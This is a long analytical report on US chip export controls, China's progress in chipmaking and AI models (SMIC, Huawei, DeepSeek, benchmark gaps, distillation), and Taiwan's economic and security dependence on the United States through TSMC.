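Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China's announcements of EUV progress were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions were pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

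China has made more progress with DUV. By July 2026 it had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). These machines could eventually protect SMIC from a ban on the ones it still buys abroad, but SMIC would still need repeated patterning.

Huawei is also trying to fit in more transistors by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It says the method raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent. It doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, because far fewer stacks work when the dies are large. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. With dies of 800 square millimetres, between 1 and 2 percent of stacks will. Careful testing can keep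 some bad dies out of the stacks, but large dies are also harder to cool and align.

### Have the controls cost China years?

By a rough measure, SMIC has fallen further behind TSMC since 2022. It began producing 14 nm chips in late 2019 and was selling 7 nm chips by mid-2022, both about four years after TSMC reached a comparable stage. SMIC's N+3 process, which came into use around 2025, has a transistor density between those of TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018 and 5 nm process of 2020, which puts SMIC about six years behind. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade, by when it would be about ten years behind.

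Some of this might have happened without the controls. New processes are difficult and expensive even for companies that can buy any machine they like. GlobalFoundries of the United States gave up on 7 nm in 2018, and Taiwan's UMC stopped at 14 nm. SMIC has gone further than either with worse equipment. However, SMIC had ordered an EUV machine and had government funding, so it would probably have adopted EUV by now if allowed. The EUV restriction dates from before 2022 and has likely done more to hold back Chinese processors than anything BIS has added since.

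The HBM controls have had a quicker and clearer effect. Huawei has redesigned half of this year's chips to avoid HBM, and its customers are paying many times last year's price for it. But Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic when they predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. With the 950PR, Huawei has probably passed that number. Its record so far fits the conclusion of CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that export controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

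### A guaranteed market for Chinese toolmakers

Critics argue that the controls will leave China with a stronger chip industry. Before the controls, a fab had little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese machine, and without customers, Chinese toolmakers could not find and fix their machines' faults. A ban on foreign machines gives them those customers. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the controls forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

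Spending supports part of this argument. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest customer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion.

China was spending heavily on chips long before the 2022 rule. Its main state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The controls may have contributed to the faster growth.

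Chinese fabs have also kept buying foreign machines when they can. Many important suppliers were earning well over 40 percent of their revenue from China in 2025, partly because customers were stockpiling before the next restriction. At Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. A fab with several years' supply of foreign equipment in storage does not need a Chinese substitute yet. Chinese toolmakers therefore have a guaranteed market mainly for the few machines that China can't buy abroad. Delays and gaps in the controls have let foreign companies keep much of the rest.

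Selling more machines would not necessarily keep China dependent either. Huawei takes foreign tools apart to copy them. Patel and colleagues attribute CXMT's rapid progress partly to Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which taught it particular steps when they sold it equipment. Chinese companies are also developing substitutes for machines they can still import. American rules leave most bonding tools uncontrolled, yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

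## How much have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only several months behind. Supporters of the controls stress the shortage of chips, while critics point to the quality of the models. Both pay less attention to how many users Chinese companies can serve, although a chip shortage should limit that number early on.

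### China's share of the world's computing power

About 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these shares on customs records and domestic production data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure by counting who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips, down from earlier years and less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. Neither figure shows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, which *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. China's own stock was probably about 2 million at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI is right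 that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of it.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines an H100-equivalent as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. The measure lets analysts add up different chips but ignores memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, even though it can answer a single user faster.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity from company statements and satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment. Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if Huawei's chips performed as well in practice as the conversion to H100-equivalents implies, which is a generous assumption. China can therefore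 attempt a run of that size, but American companies can attempt many more such runs.

The best-known comparison between laboratories comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, he said DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of leading American laboratories with about a twentieth of their computing power. He also said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*).

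DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. That suggests the leak was real, though some of the numbers in the minutes could still be wrong. Liang was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to blame DeepSeek's weaknesses on a lack of chips.

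The one-to-twenty ratio applies to DeepSeek and shouldn't be used for the two countries as a whole. DeepSeek is small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top laboratories.

### How many months behind?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, and every model that led the index in that period was American. A later Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This is a fair guide to China's position because Chinese companies have made the strongest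 recent open-weight models.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

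CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that every 400 additional points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

The difference between the two models varied widely from test to test.

| Test | What it measures | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
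|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Working out abstract visual rules | Partly | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |

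One explanation is that developers train on public questions or very similar material, so their models do worse on unfamiliar tasks. But the hacking challenges are public too, and DeepSeek's model did badly on them. The mathematics test also leaves little room for a difference, because both models score close to full marks.

V4 Pro compared better on the tests DeepSeek chose, where CAISI found that it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's reasoning three to six months behind the frontier. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. CAISI is part of the department that writes the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and published its method.

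The next two leading Chinese models did better. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it roughly equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, not far below GPT-5.5, but only 42 percent on the unpublished PortBench.

In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

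Government tests of K3's hacking ability are evidence against that view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Hacking is only one skill, and the set of tests was limited. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

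Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent. Such figures depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, the same two models are 3 points apart in school mathematics and 34 points apart on PortBench.

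The most defensible estimate of Chinese AI's lag in mid-2026 is six to eight months. The lag is shorter on public coding tests and probably longer on unfamiliar tasks.

### What DeepSeek's V3 cost

DeepSeek is the company that comes up most often in the argument about the controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing time for the final training of V3 on 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | Chip-hours |
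|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Later training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The whole cluster would take about eight weeks to do this. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $5.576 million, which many people took for the cost of developing V3.

The paper notes that the total leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a model to see whether it matters. Engineers also abandon some training runs that go wrong or prove unpromising. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a large project's computing power. If V3's final run took a fifth, the whole project needed about 14 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on the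 same cluster.

V3 was still remarkably efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better despite training for 30.84 million hours on the superior H100, eleven times as many as V3. The paper concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely halt progress in the countries they target. V3 is a poor test of that claim, because the H800 kept all of the H100's processing power and was legal to sell to China until late 2023. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

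### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's later work has largely focused on getting more out of limited hardware. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. On a million-token text, it needs 27 percent of the previous version's computation per token and 10 percent of its memory for stored intermediate results. DeepSeek also has chips exchange data while they calculate. It reports that each gigabyte per second of link speed can then support about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that faster links beyond that bring little benefit. Slower links like the H800's would therefore matter less to a model designed this way.

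A common approximation for the size of a training run is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ used as an example earlier. DeepSeek's reported 20,000 chips could perform that many operations in two weeks. But Liang said the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on the same amount of text would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for more than seven months, leaving none for research or users. According to the minutes, DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

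It isn't clear how much Huawei's chips contributed to training DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek tested its method of overlapping calculation and data exchange on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that "training" covers several stages. They judge that the 16,000 Huawei chips Liang reportedly mentioned could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, in which a model mostly generates and scores answers. They found no proof that Huawei's chips did the main training, for which DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips.

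Another Chinese company, Meituan, best known for food delivery, reported that it trained LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia chips, using more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this feasible and estimate that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and 33 days. The memory that Meituan described suggests chips like Huawei's Ascend 910B, some of which contain dies made by TSMC, so the accelerators may not have been made entirely in China. LongCat 2.0 performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

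### Too few chips for the users?

The clearest public sign of a shortage came when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It limited availability and charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The company expected V4 Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered Ascend 950 systems in quantity later in the year.

The price fell much sooner. In May DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut permanent, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. If the price of Flash stayed the same, Pro then cost about three times as much as Flash. DeepSeek may have found more chips or may have been responding to competitors, so the cut doesn't prove the shortage had ended.

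Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that customers paying for access to DeepSeek's models use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. They calculate that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if most requests went to Flash, the smaller model, but only about 3 to 5 trillion if all of them went to Pro. DeepSeek can therefore probably serve its present customers if most of them accept Flash.

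Demand for DeepSeek's services might be higher if the company sought it. Liang admitted that the company had considered closing its consumer products in 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Outsiders cannot measure unmet demand by counting waiting users if a company turns users away or never tries to attract them.

Revenue is a rough measure of scale. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This understates how widely people use Chinese models, because prices are low and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. But companies outside China can run these models on Nvidia chips, so their popularity abroad is weak evidence of how much computing power China has.

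### What has kept the gap short?

A simple calculation shows how surprising a gap of six to eight months is. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed to match a given model to a third each year. A laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods would match the leader's current model after:

ln 20 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years

If the laboratory also doubled its own computing power every year, it would need about 1.7 years. DeepSeek's eight months is much less than either.

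Chinese companies have had more chips than the rules were meant to allow. They stockpiled chips before each new restriction, smuggled others in and rented more abroad.

Chinese laboratories have also had to economise more than American ones. Their methods don't give them a lasting advantage, though, because DeepSeek and others publish them and American laboratories can apply them to many more chips. Publication also helps whichever laboratory is behind, because it can skip the failed experiments, which may account for most of the computing power used to develop a new method. DeepSeek's V4 paper, for example, describes using a training technique called Muon that other researchers had published and improved.

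Distillation may save even more computing power. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the computing power that went into the strong model without paying for it. The technique is common, and DeepSeek trained separate V4 models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine them into one.

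On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

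Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither side has published evidence that settles how much distillation contributed.

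The test results are consistent with some copying. Imitating another model should help most with the kinds of questions the developer thought to ask it, and Chinese models do worst on unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. But a model trained with too little computing power could show the same pattern without any copying.

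If distillation matters a great deal, the gap in months between Chinese and American models is a misleading measure of the controls' effect. A company that trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models can stay close behind for years and still be unable to overtake the leader.

### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if the United States had never restricted chip exports. The present gap could come from the controls, or from Chinese companies' smaller budgets, which Liang also mentioned. American cloud companies have spent so much on data centres that China's share of the world's computing power might have fallen even without the controls.

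Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more Nvidia chips, judging by the high price of H200 servers in China and the orders for Nvidia's weaker cards. But by late 2026 Beijing was holding back chips too, so the American controls were not the only cause of the shortage. The controls also made Chinese companies put more effort into efficiency and into Huawei's chips.

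The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but their effect on its best models is harder to see. The effect may be small because better methods and copying make up for missing chips. Or it may be delayed, because chips that China bought in 2023 still work and the gap grows only gradually as American companies add newer ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will worsen as its demand for computing power grows.

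There is little evidence so far for the second interpretation, that the effect is merely late. China's share of computing power had been falling by the end of 2025, but the gap between American and Chinese models did not widen in the first half of 2026 and may have narrowed. If the effect is late, the gap on unpublished tests should start to grow within the next few years. If it stays at six to eight months while China's share keeps falling, this interpretation will be hard to defend. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the same kind of tests and measure the gap in ability as well as in months, because a six-month gap means a larger difference in ability when progress is fast.

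Training run sizes may give an earlier warning. If Moonshot used as much text as Meituan, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume, K3's main training took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If Chinese runs stay near that size while American ones grow, Chinese laboratories will depend increasingly on better methods.

Two changes in access could also help separate the explanations. From February 2027, the new licence requirement should limit large rentals from existing data centres abroad. If the companies that relied most on rented chips then fall behind other Chinese developers, rental had been hiding part of the controls' effect. Distillation had been making up for missing chips if American laboratories manage to block it on a large scale and Chinese models soon do worse on new tasks.

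## What does Taiwan's chip industry depend on the United States for?

The export controls reach many Chinese buyers through TSMC, which obeys them because it can't do without its American suppliers and customers. Taiwan's chipmakers rely much more on American orders and machines, and on the hope of American help if China attacks, than on American investment. People often describe the relationship as a dependence on investment, which was fair in the 1960s, when American companies built some of Taiwan's first electronics factories. Today TSMC pays for its own growth, and Taiwan as a whole sends more capital abroad than it receives.

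### Where the founding money came from

General Instrument, Texas Instruments and other American companies opened their own plants in Taiwan in the 1960s to assemble electronic parts, because wages there were low. Workers learned to package finished chips but not to make them.

In 1976 a Taiwanese government laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed a chipmaking process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers to RCA's plants for training. RCA received fees and took no share in the business. The laboratory used what it had learned to set up UMC, Taiwan's first big chip manufacturer, in 1980.

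Morris Chang, who had trained in America and worked at Texas Instruments for 25 years, founded TSMC in 1987 without a major American investor. Intel and Texas Instruments both refused his requests for money. Taiwan's government provided almost half of the starting capital, the Dutch company Philips a little over a quarter, and private Taiwanese investors most of the rest. Philips also contributed technology and patent licences. It sold its last TSMC shares in 2008.

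### Who owns TSMC now

American investors bought in later. In December 2025, 20.49 percent of TSMC's shares were held through depositary receipts, certificates that trade in New York and each represent five ordinary shares. TSMC lists this as its largest shareholding. Taiwan's National Development Fund, which invests for the government, came next with 6.38 percent, followed by the government of Singapore with 2.08 percent and Norway's central bank with 1.81 percent. Two funds run by the American company Vanguard together held 2.64 percent.

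Seven of the ten largest holdings in TSMC are foreign, and together they make up 28.7 percent of its shares. Including smaller shareholders, foreigners have owned roughly 70 to 75 percent of the company in recent years. The American share is hard to calculate because anyone can buy the certificates traded in New York, and many American funds hold ordinary shares bought in Taipei.

Foreign ownership of this kind gives TSMC very little money. When a pension fund in Boston buys TSMC shares on the stock market, it pays the previous owner. TSMC receives money only when it issues new shares, which it has rarely needed to do. Equity covered 69 percent of its assets at the end of 2025, according to TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Based on TSMC's *2025Q4 Unconsolidated Financial Statements*, about 94 percent of shareholders' equity was profit the company had kept, so payments for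 new shares over its whole history account for 6 percent at most.

TSMC's current profits more than cover its building programme, the largest in its history. In the third quarter of 2026 its operations brought in NT$919.8 billion (about $29 billion) in cash, and it spent NT$443.2 billion on plant and equipment, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. TSMC had about NT$2.99 trillion in cash after subtracting its debts, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. That would pay for about a year and a half of construction at this year's record rate, even if the company earned nothing. It can also borrow cheaply in Taiwan, where it sold bonds in November 2025 at interest rates of 1.50 to 1.58 percent.

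If American investors sold their shares, the price would fall, which would hurt Taiwanese savers and TSMC employees who own stock, but the fabs would keep running. Shareholders take money out of the company through dividends. The dividend for the second quarter of 2026 is NT$7 a share, or about $5.7 billion in total, and more than $1 billion of that will go to holders of the New York certificates.

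Americans have more influence on TSMC's board. Five of its ten directors used to lead American companies or universities, including Michael Splinter, former head of the toolmaker Applied Materials, and Rafael Reif, former president of MIT. TSMC would find their knowledge and contacts harder to replace than shareholders' money.

### Direct investment in both directions

Some American companies still own factories in Taiwan. The most important is Micron, which makes much of its DRAM there. In 2016 it paid about $4 billion for the shares it didn't already own in Inotera, a Taiwanese memory maker. Micron's departure would greatly reduce Taiwan's memory production. Toolmakers and materials companies have built training centres and plants near TSMC's fabs, and Nvidia is planning a large office in Taipei. Most of these companies came to serve an industry that was already there, so their investment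 is more a result of Taiwan's success than a cause of it.

TSMC's planned investment in the United States is much larger. The company has pledged $265 billion for Arizona and is considering a second American site, in Texas. It may invest less than it pledged or take many years to do so, but even a tenth of the pledge would be more than six times what Micron paid for Inotera.

Taiwan's national accounts are even harder to reconcile with dependence on foreign capital. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a calculation by *The Economist* that Taiwan has had the world's largest current-account surplus this century as a share of output, excluding trading hubs and oil states. A country with such a surplus earns more from the rest of the world than it spends there, and by definition it lends or invests the difference abroad. Taiwan's life insurers hold much of that money in dollar assets, so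 Taiwanese savers help to finance the United States even though American savers own a large part of TSMC.

### American orders

TSMC depends heavily on American customers, and increasingly on those that buy chips for AI. The table shows shares of its revenue, and the earlier figures come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

| Share of TSMC's revenue | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 |
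|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American customers | 75% | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| High-performance computing | 53% | 57% | 55% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 35% | 30% | 32% | 21% |

North American customers spent about $37 billion with TSMC in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes chips for products sold elsewhere. A processor for an iPhone sold in Germany counts, for example, because TSMC's customer is Apple.

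The share that comes from AI chips is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* indicates that TSMC's "high-performance computing" category includes AI accelerators, but also networking chips and ordinary processors for servers and personal computers. The 68 percent is therefore an upper limit on AI's share. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose by about NT$504 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and this category provided roughly 90 percent of the increase. Demand for personal computers can't explain growth on that scale, so most of it must come from AI.

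TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, but its ten largest provided 76 percent of revenue in 2024, up from 68 percent two years earlier, according to TechSoda's *TSMC's 2024 annual report*. The largest alone provided 22 percent. If two or three American companies cut their spending on data centres, TSMC would lose revenue within months.

TSMC could survive a severe cut in American orders. Its operating profit was 58.7 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so even if it couldn't reduce its costs at all, it would have to lose about three-quarters of its North American sales before it made an operating loss. But it could not easily replace those buyers. If it lost all its American customers, the others would have to order almost five times as much as they do now to make up the difference. China, the obvious alternative market, provided 9 percent of revenue at the end of 2025, but American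 rules keep TSMC from making most advanced chips for Chinese companies.

### What TSMC can't make for itself

TSMC no longer depends on others to teach it how to make chips. It spent NT$246 billion (about $7.9 billion) on research and development in 2025. By its own count, it has almost 79,000 patents worldwide, and only one company received more American patents in 2025. It still works with American scientists, and nine of the twelve foreign universities it names as research partners are in the United States. But it also supports courses at 19 Taiwanese universities, with more than 19,000 students, to train its future engineers.

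TSMC relies on US companies for machines to make its transistors, even when it holds the patents on their design. Applied Materials and Lam Research supply machines that deposit and etch material, and KLA supplies machines that find defects. All three are based in California. The EUV machines that TSMC buys from ASML, a Dutch company, also contain a light source developed by ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

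Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the American toolmakers, and its machines could replace some of theirs. Retuning TSMC's production lines for the Japanese machines would probably take years, and there may be no good substitute for the American machines at some steps.

TSMC's customers rely on American technology too. To design a chip for a new process, they need software that accounts for what TSMC's machines can reliably print. TSMC works with 13 suppliers of design software and certifies their programs for each of its advanced processes. The two biggest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. They can't prepare their programs for a new process without technical details from TSMC, so neither side could easily end the relationship.

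### A trade surplus of $150 billion

Taiwan exported $198.27 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, 78 percent more than in 2024 and about three times as much as in 2021. The United States is now Taiwan's largest export market. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States rose from $64.7 billion in 2024 to $150.1 billion in 2025, which implies that it bought about $48 billion of American goods in 2025, only 3 percent more than the year before.

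Servers and other computer equipment account for much of the growth. The export figure overstates what Taiwan earns from this trade because it includes the value of American designs. Suppose Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 to make an accelerator and sells it for $35,000 to a Taiwanese company, which puts it in a server. When that company ships the server to Texas, the full $35,000 counts as a Taiwanese export, although $25,000 went to Nvidia in California.

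The trade also depends on American tariff policy. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units from all countries in the first half of 2026, and importers paid almost none of the 25 percent duty on advanced chips because of an exemption for data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported in August that the exemption was in question. A 25 percent duty on all those goods would have been about $36 billion. American companies building data centres would have paid much of it, which gives Washington a reason to be careful about threatening to end the exemption.

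### Arms and the expectation of help

The United States is the only country that regularly sells Taiwan major weapons. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits Washington to providing arms for the island's defence, but doesn't promise that American forces would fight. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved arms sales of about $11 billion, the largest package for Taiwan up to then.

Taiwan could afford to buy weapons from another supplier, if it had one. TSMC alone made a net profit of more than twice that amount in the third quarter of 2026. But other governments fear Chinese retaliation, and none could offer the military help that the United States might provide in a war.

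Taiwan's chip industry relies on the possibility that the United States would defend the island. A fab takes years to build and more years to pay for itself, so TSMC and its customers are counting on Taiwan remaining at peace. Many Taiwanese also fear that the United States would have less reason to defend them if it could get its chips elsewhere.

### Which side could replace the other sooner?

American AI companies would struggle just as much to replace TSMC. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost all AI companies were working with it and that demand still far exceeded supply, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Samsung, the next largest foundry, earned $12.63 billion in all of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). North American customers now spend almost three times that much with TSMC in a single quarter.

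Samsung and Intel can take some of the work, but they can't use a design made for another foundry without changes. Engineers have to adapt it to the new foundry's manufacturing rules, order new masks and test the result, which can take a year or more. Even customers that want their own factories may end up relying on TSMC. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab and are discussing a partnership with TSMC. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said several arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the plant.

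If all trade between Taiwan and the United States stopped tomorrow, Taiwan would probably suffer first. TSMC would begin to run short of American parts and servicing for its machines, and it would lose most of its orders. American AI companies would stop receiving new chips but could keep using the ones they had, as Chinese developers have done under the export controls. Apple would be worse off than the AI companies, because only TSMC makes its most advanced processors and Apple has to sell new phones every year.

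The United States has a better chance than Taiwan of eventually replacing its partner. It is trying to build up chip production at home, while Taiwan has no comparable plan to replace American machines, customers or military support. Taiwan's chip industry could do without American shareholders' money fairly quickly, but finding new customers or suppliers would take years, and Taiwan has no other protector to turn to.

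The American effort will be slow as well. TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and only five or six elsewhere. One of the new Taiwanese plants, a 3 nm fab in Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2028. The United States is also relying mainly on TSMC to build its most advanced new capacity, so it may become less dependent on factories in Taiwan while remaining just as dependent on TSMC.

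## What has Taiwan agreed to build in the United States, and what does it get in return?

The United States hopes to depend less on factories in Taiwan by persuading Taiwanese companies to build some in America. Under a deal of 15 January 2026, those companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. In return, Washington agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. It also promised chipmakers that build in America better treatment under any wider chip tariff. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is by far the largest project, with one fab in production, others under construction and several more planned.

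### What each side promised

The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the offices that serve as their embassies signed the deal. The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the governments did not release the text. The main public account is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*.

Companies are to invest the first $250 billion in factories and research for chips, energy and AI. The credit guarantees are for other Taiwanese businesses that might follow, such as suppliers of chemicals and parts. If one of them borrows to build in Arizona and can't repay, the guarantor covers some or all of the lender's loss. Taiwan therefore spends money only when borrowers default. TSMC pays for its growth out of profits and needs little such help, but a small supplier might not get a loan without it.

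The first round of the guarantee scheme raised $1.375 billion, with 15 banks taking part, according to the Taiwanese Central News Agency's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). If that money is a reserve against losses, it can support loans worth several times as much, but still far less than $250 billion.

Washington agreed to cut its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods, a general duty that President Trump had set country by country, to 15 percent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The cut would save the importer of a $100,000 Taiwanese machine tool $5,000. Washington also capped its separate duties on Taiwanese car parts and timber at 15 percent and dropped the reciprocal tariff on generic medicines and aircraft components.

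In a later trade agreement, Taiwan also promised to lower its trade barriers and buy more American goods. The Council on Foreign Relations lists $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil, $25.2 billion of power equipment, and $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines. These purchases total $84.8 billion, a little over half of Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States in 2025 alone, so they will not balance trade between the two.

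Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, still had to review the January deal after the two sides signed it. Opposition parties hold a majority there, and it is unclear whether lawmakers have finished the review. TSMC can build in Arizona without parliament's approval, but the government would probably need that approval to cut Taiwan's own tariffs.

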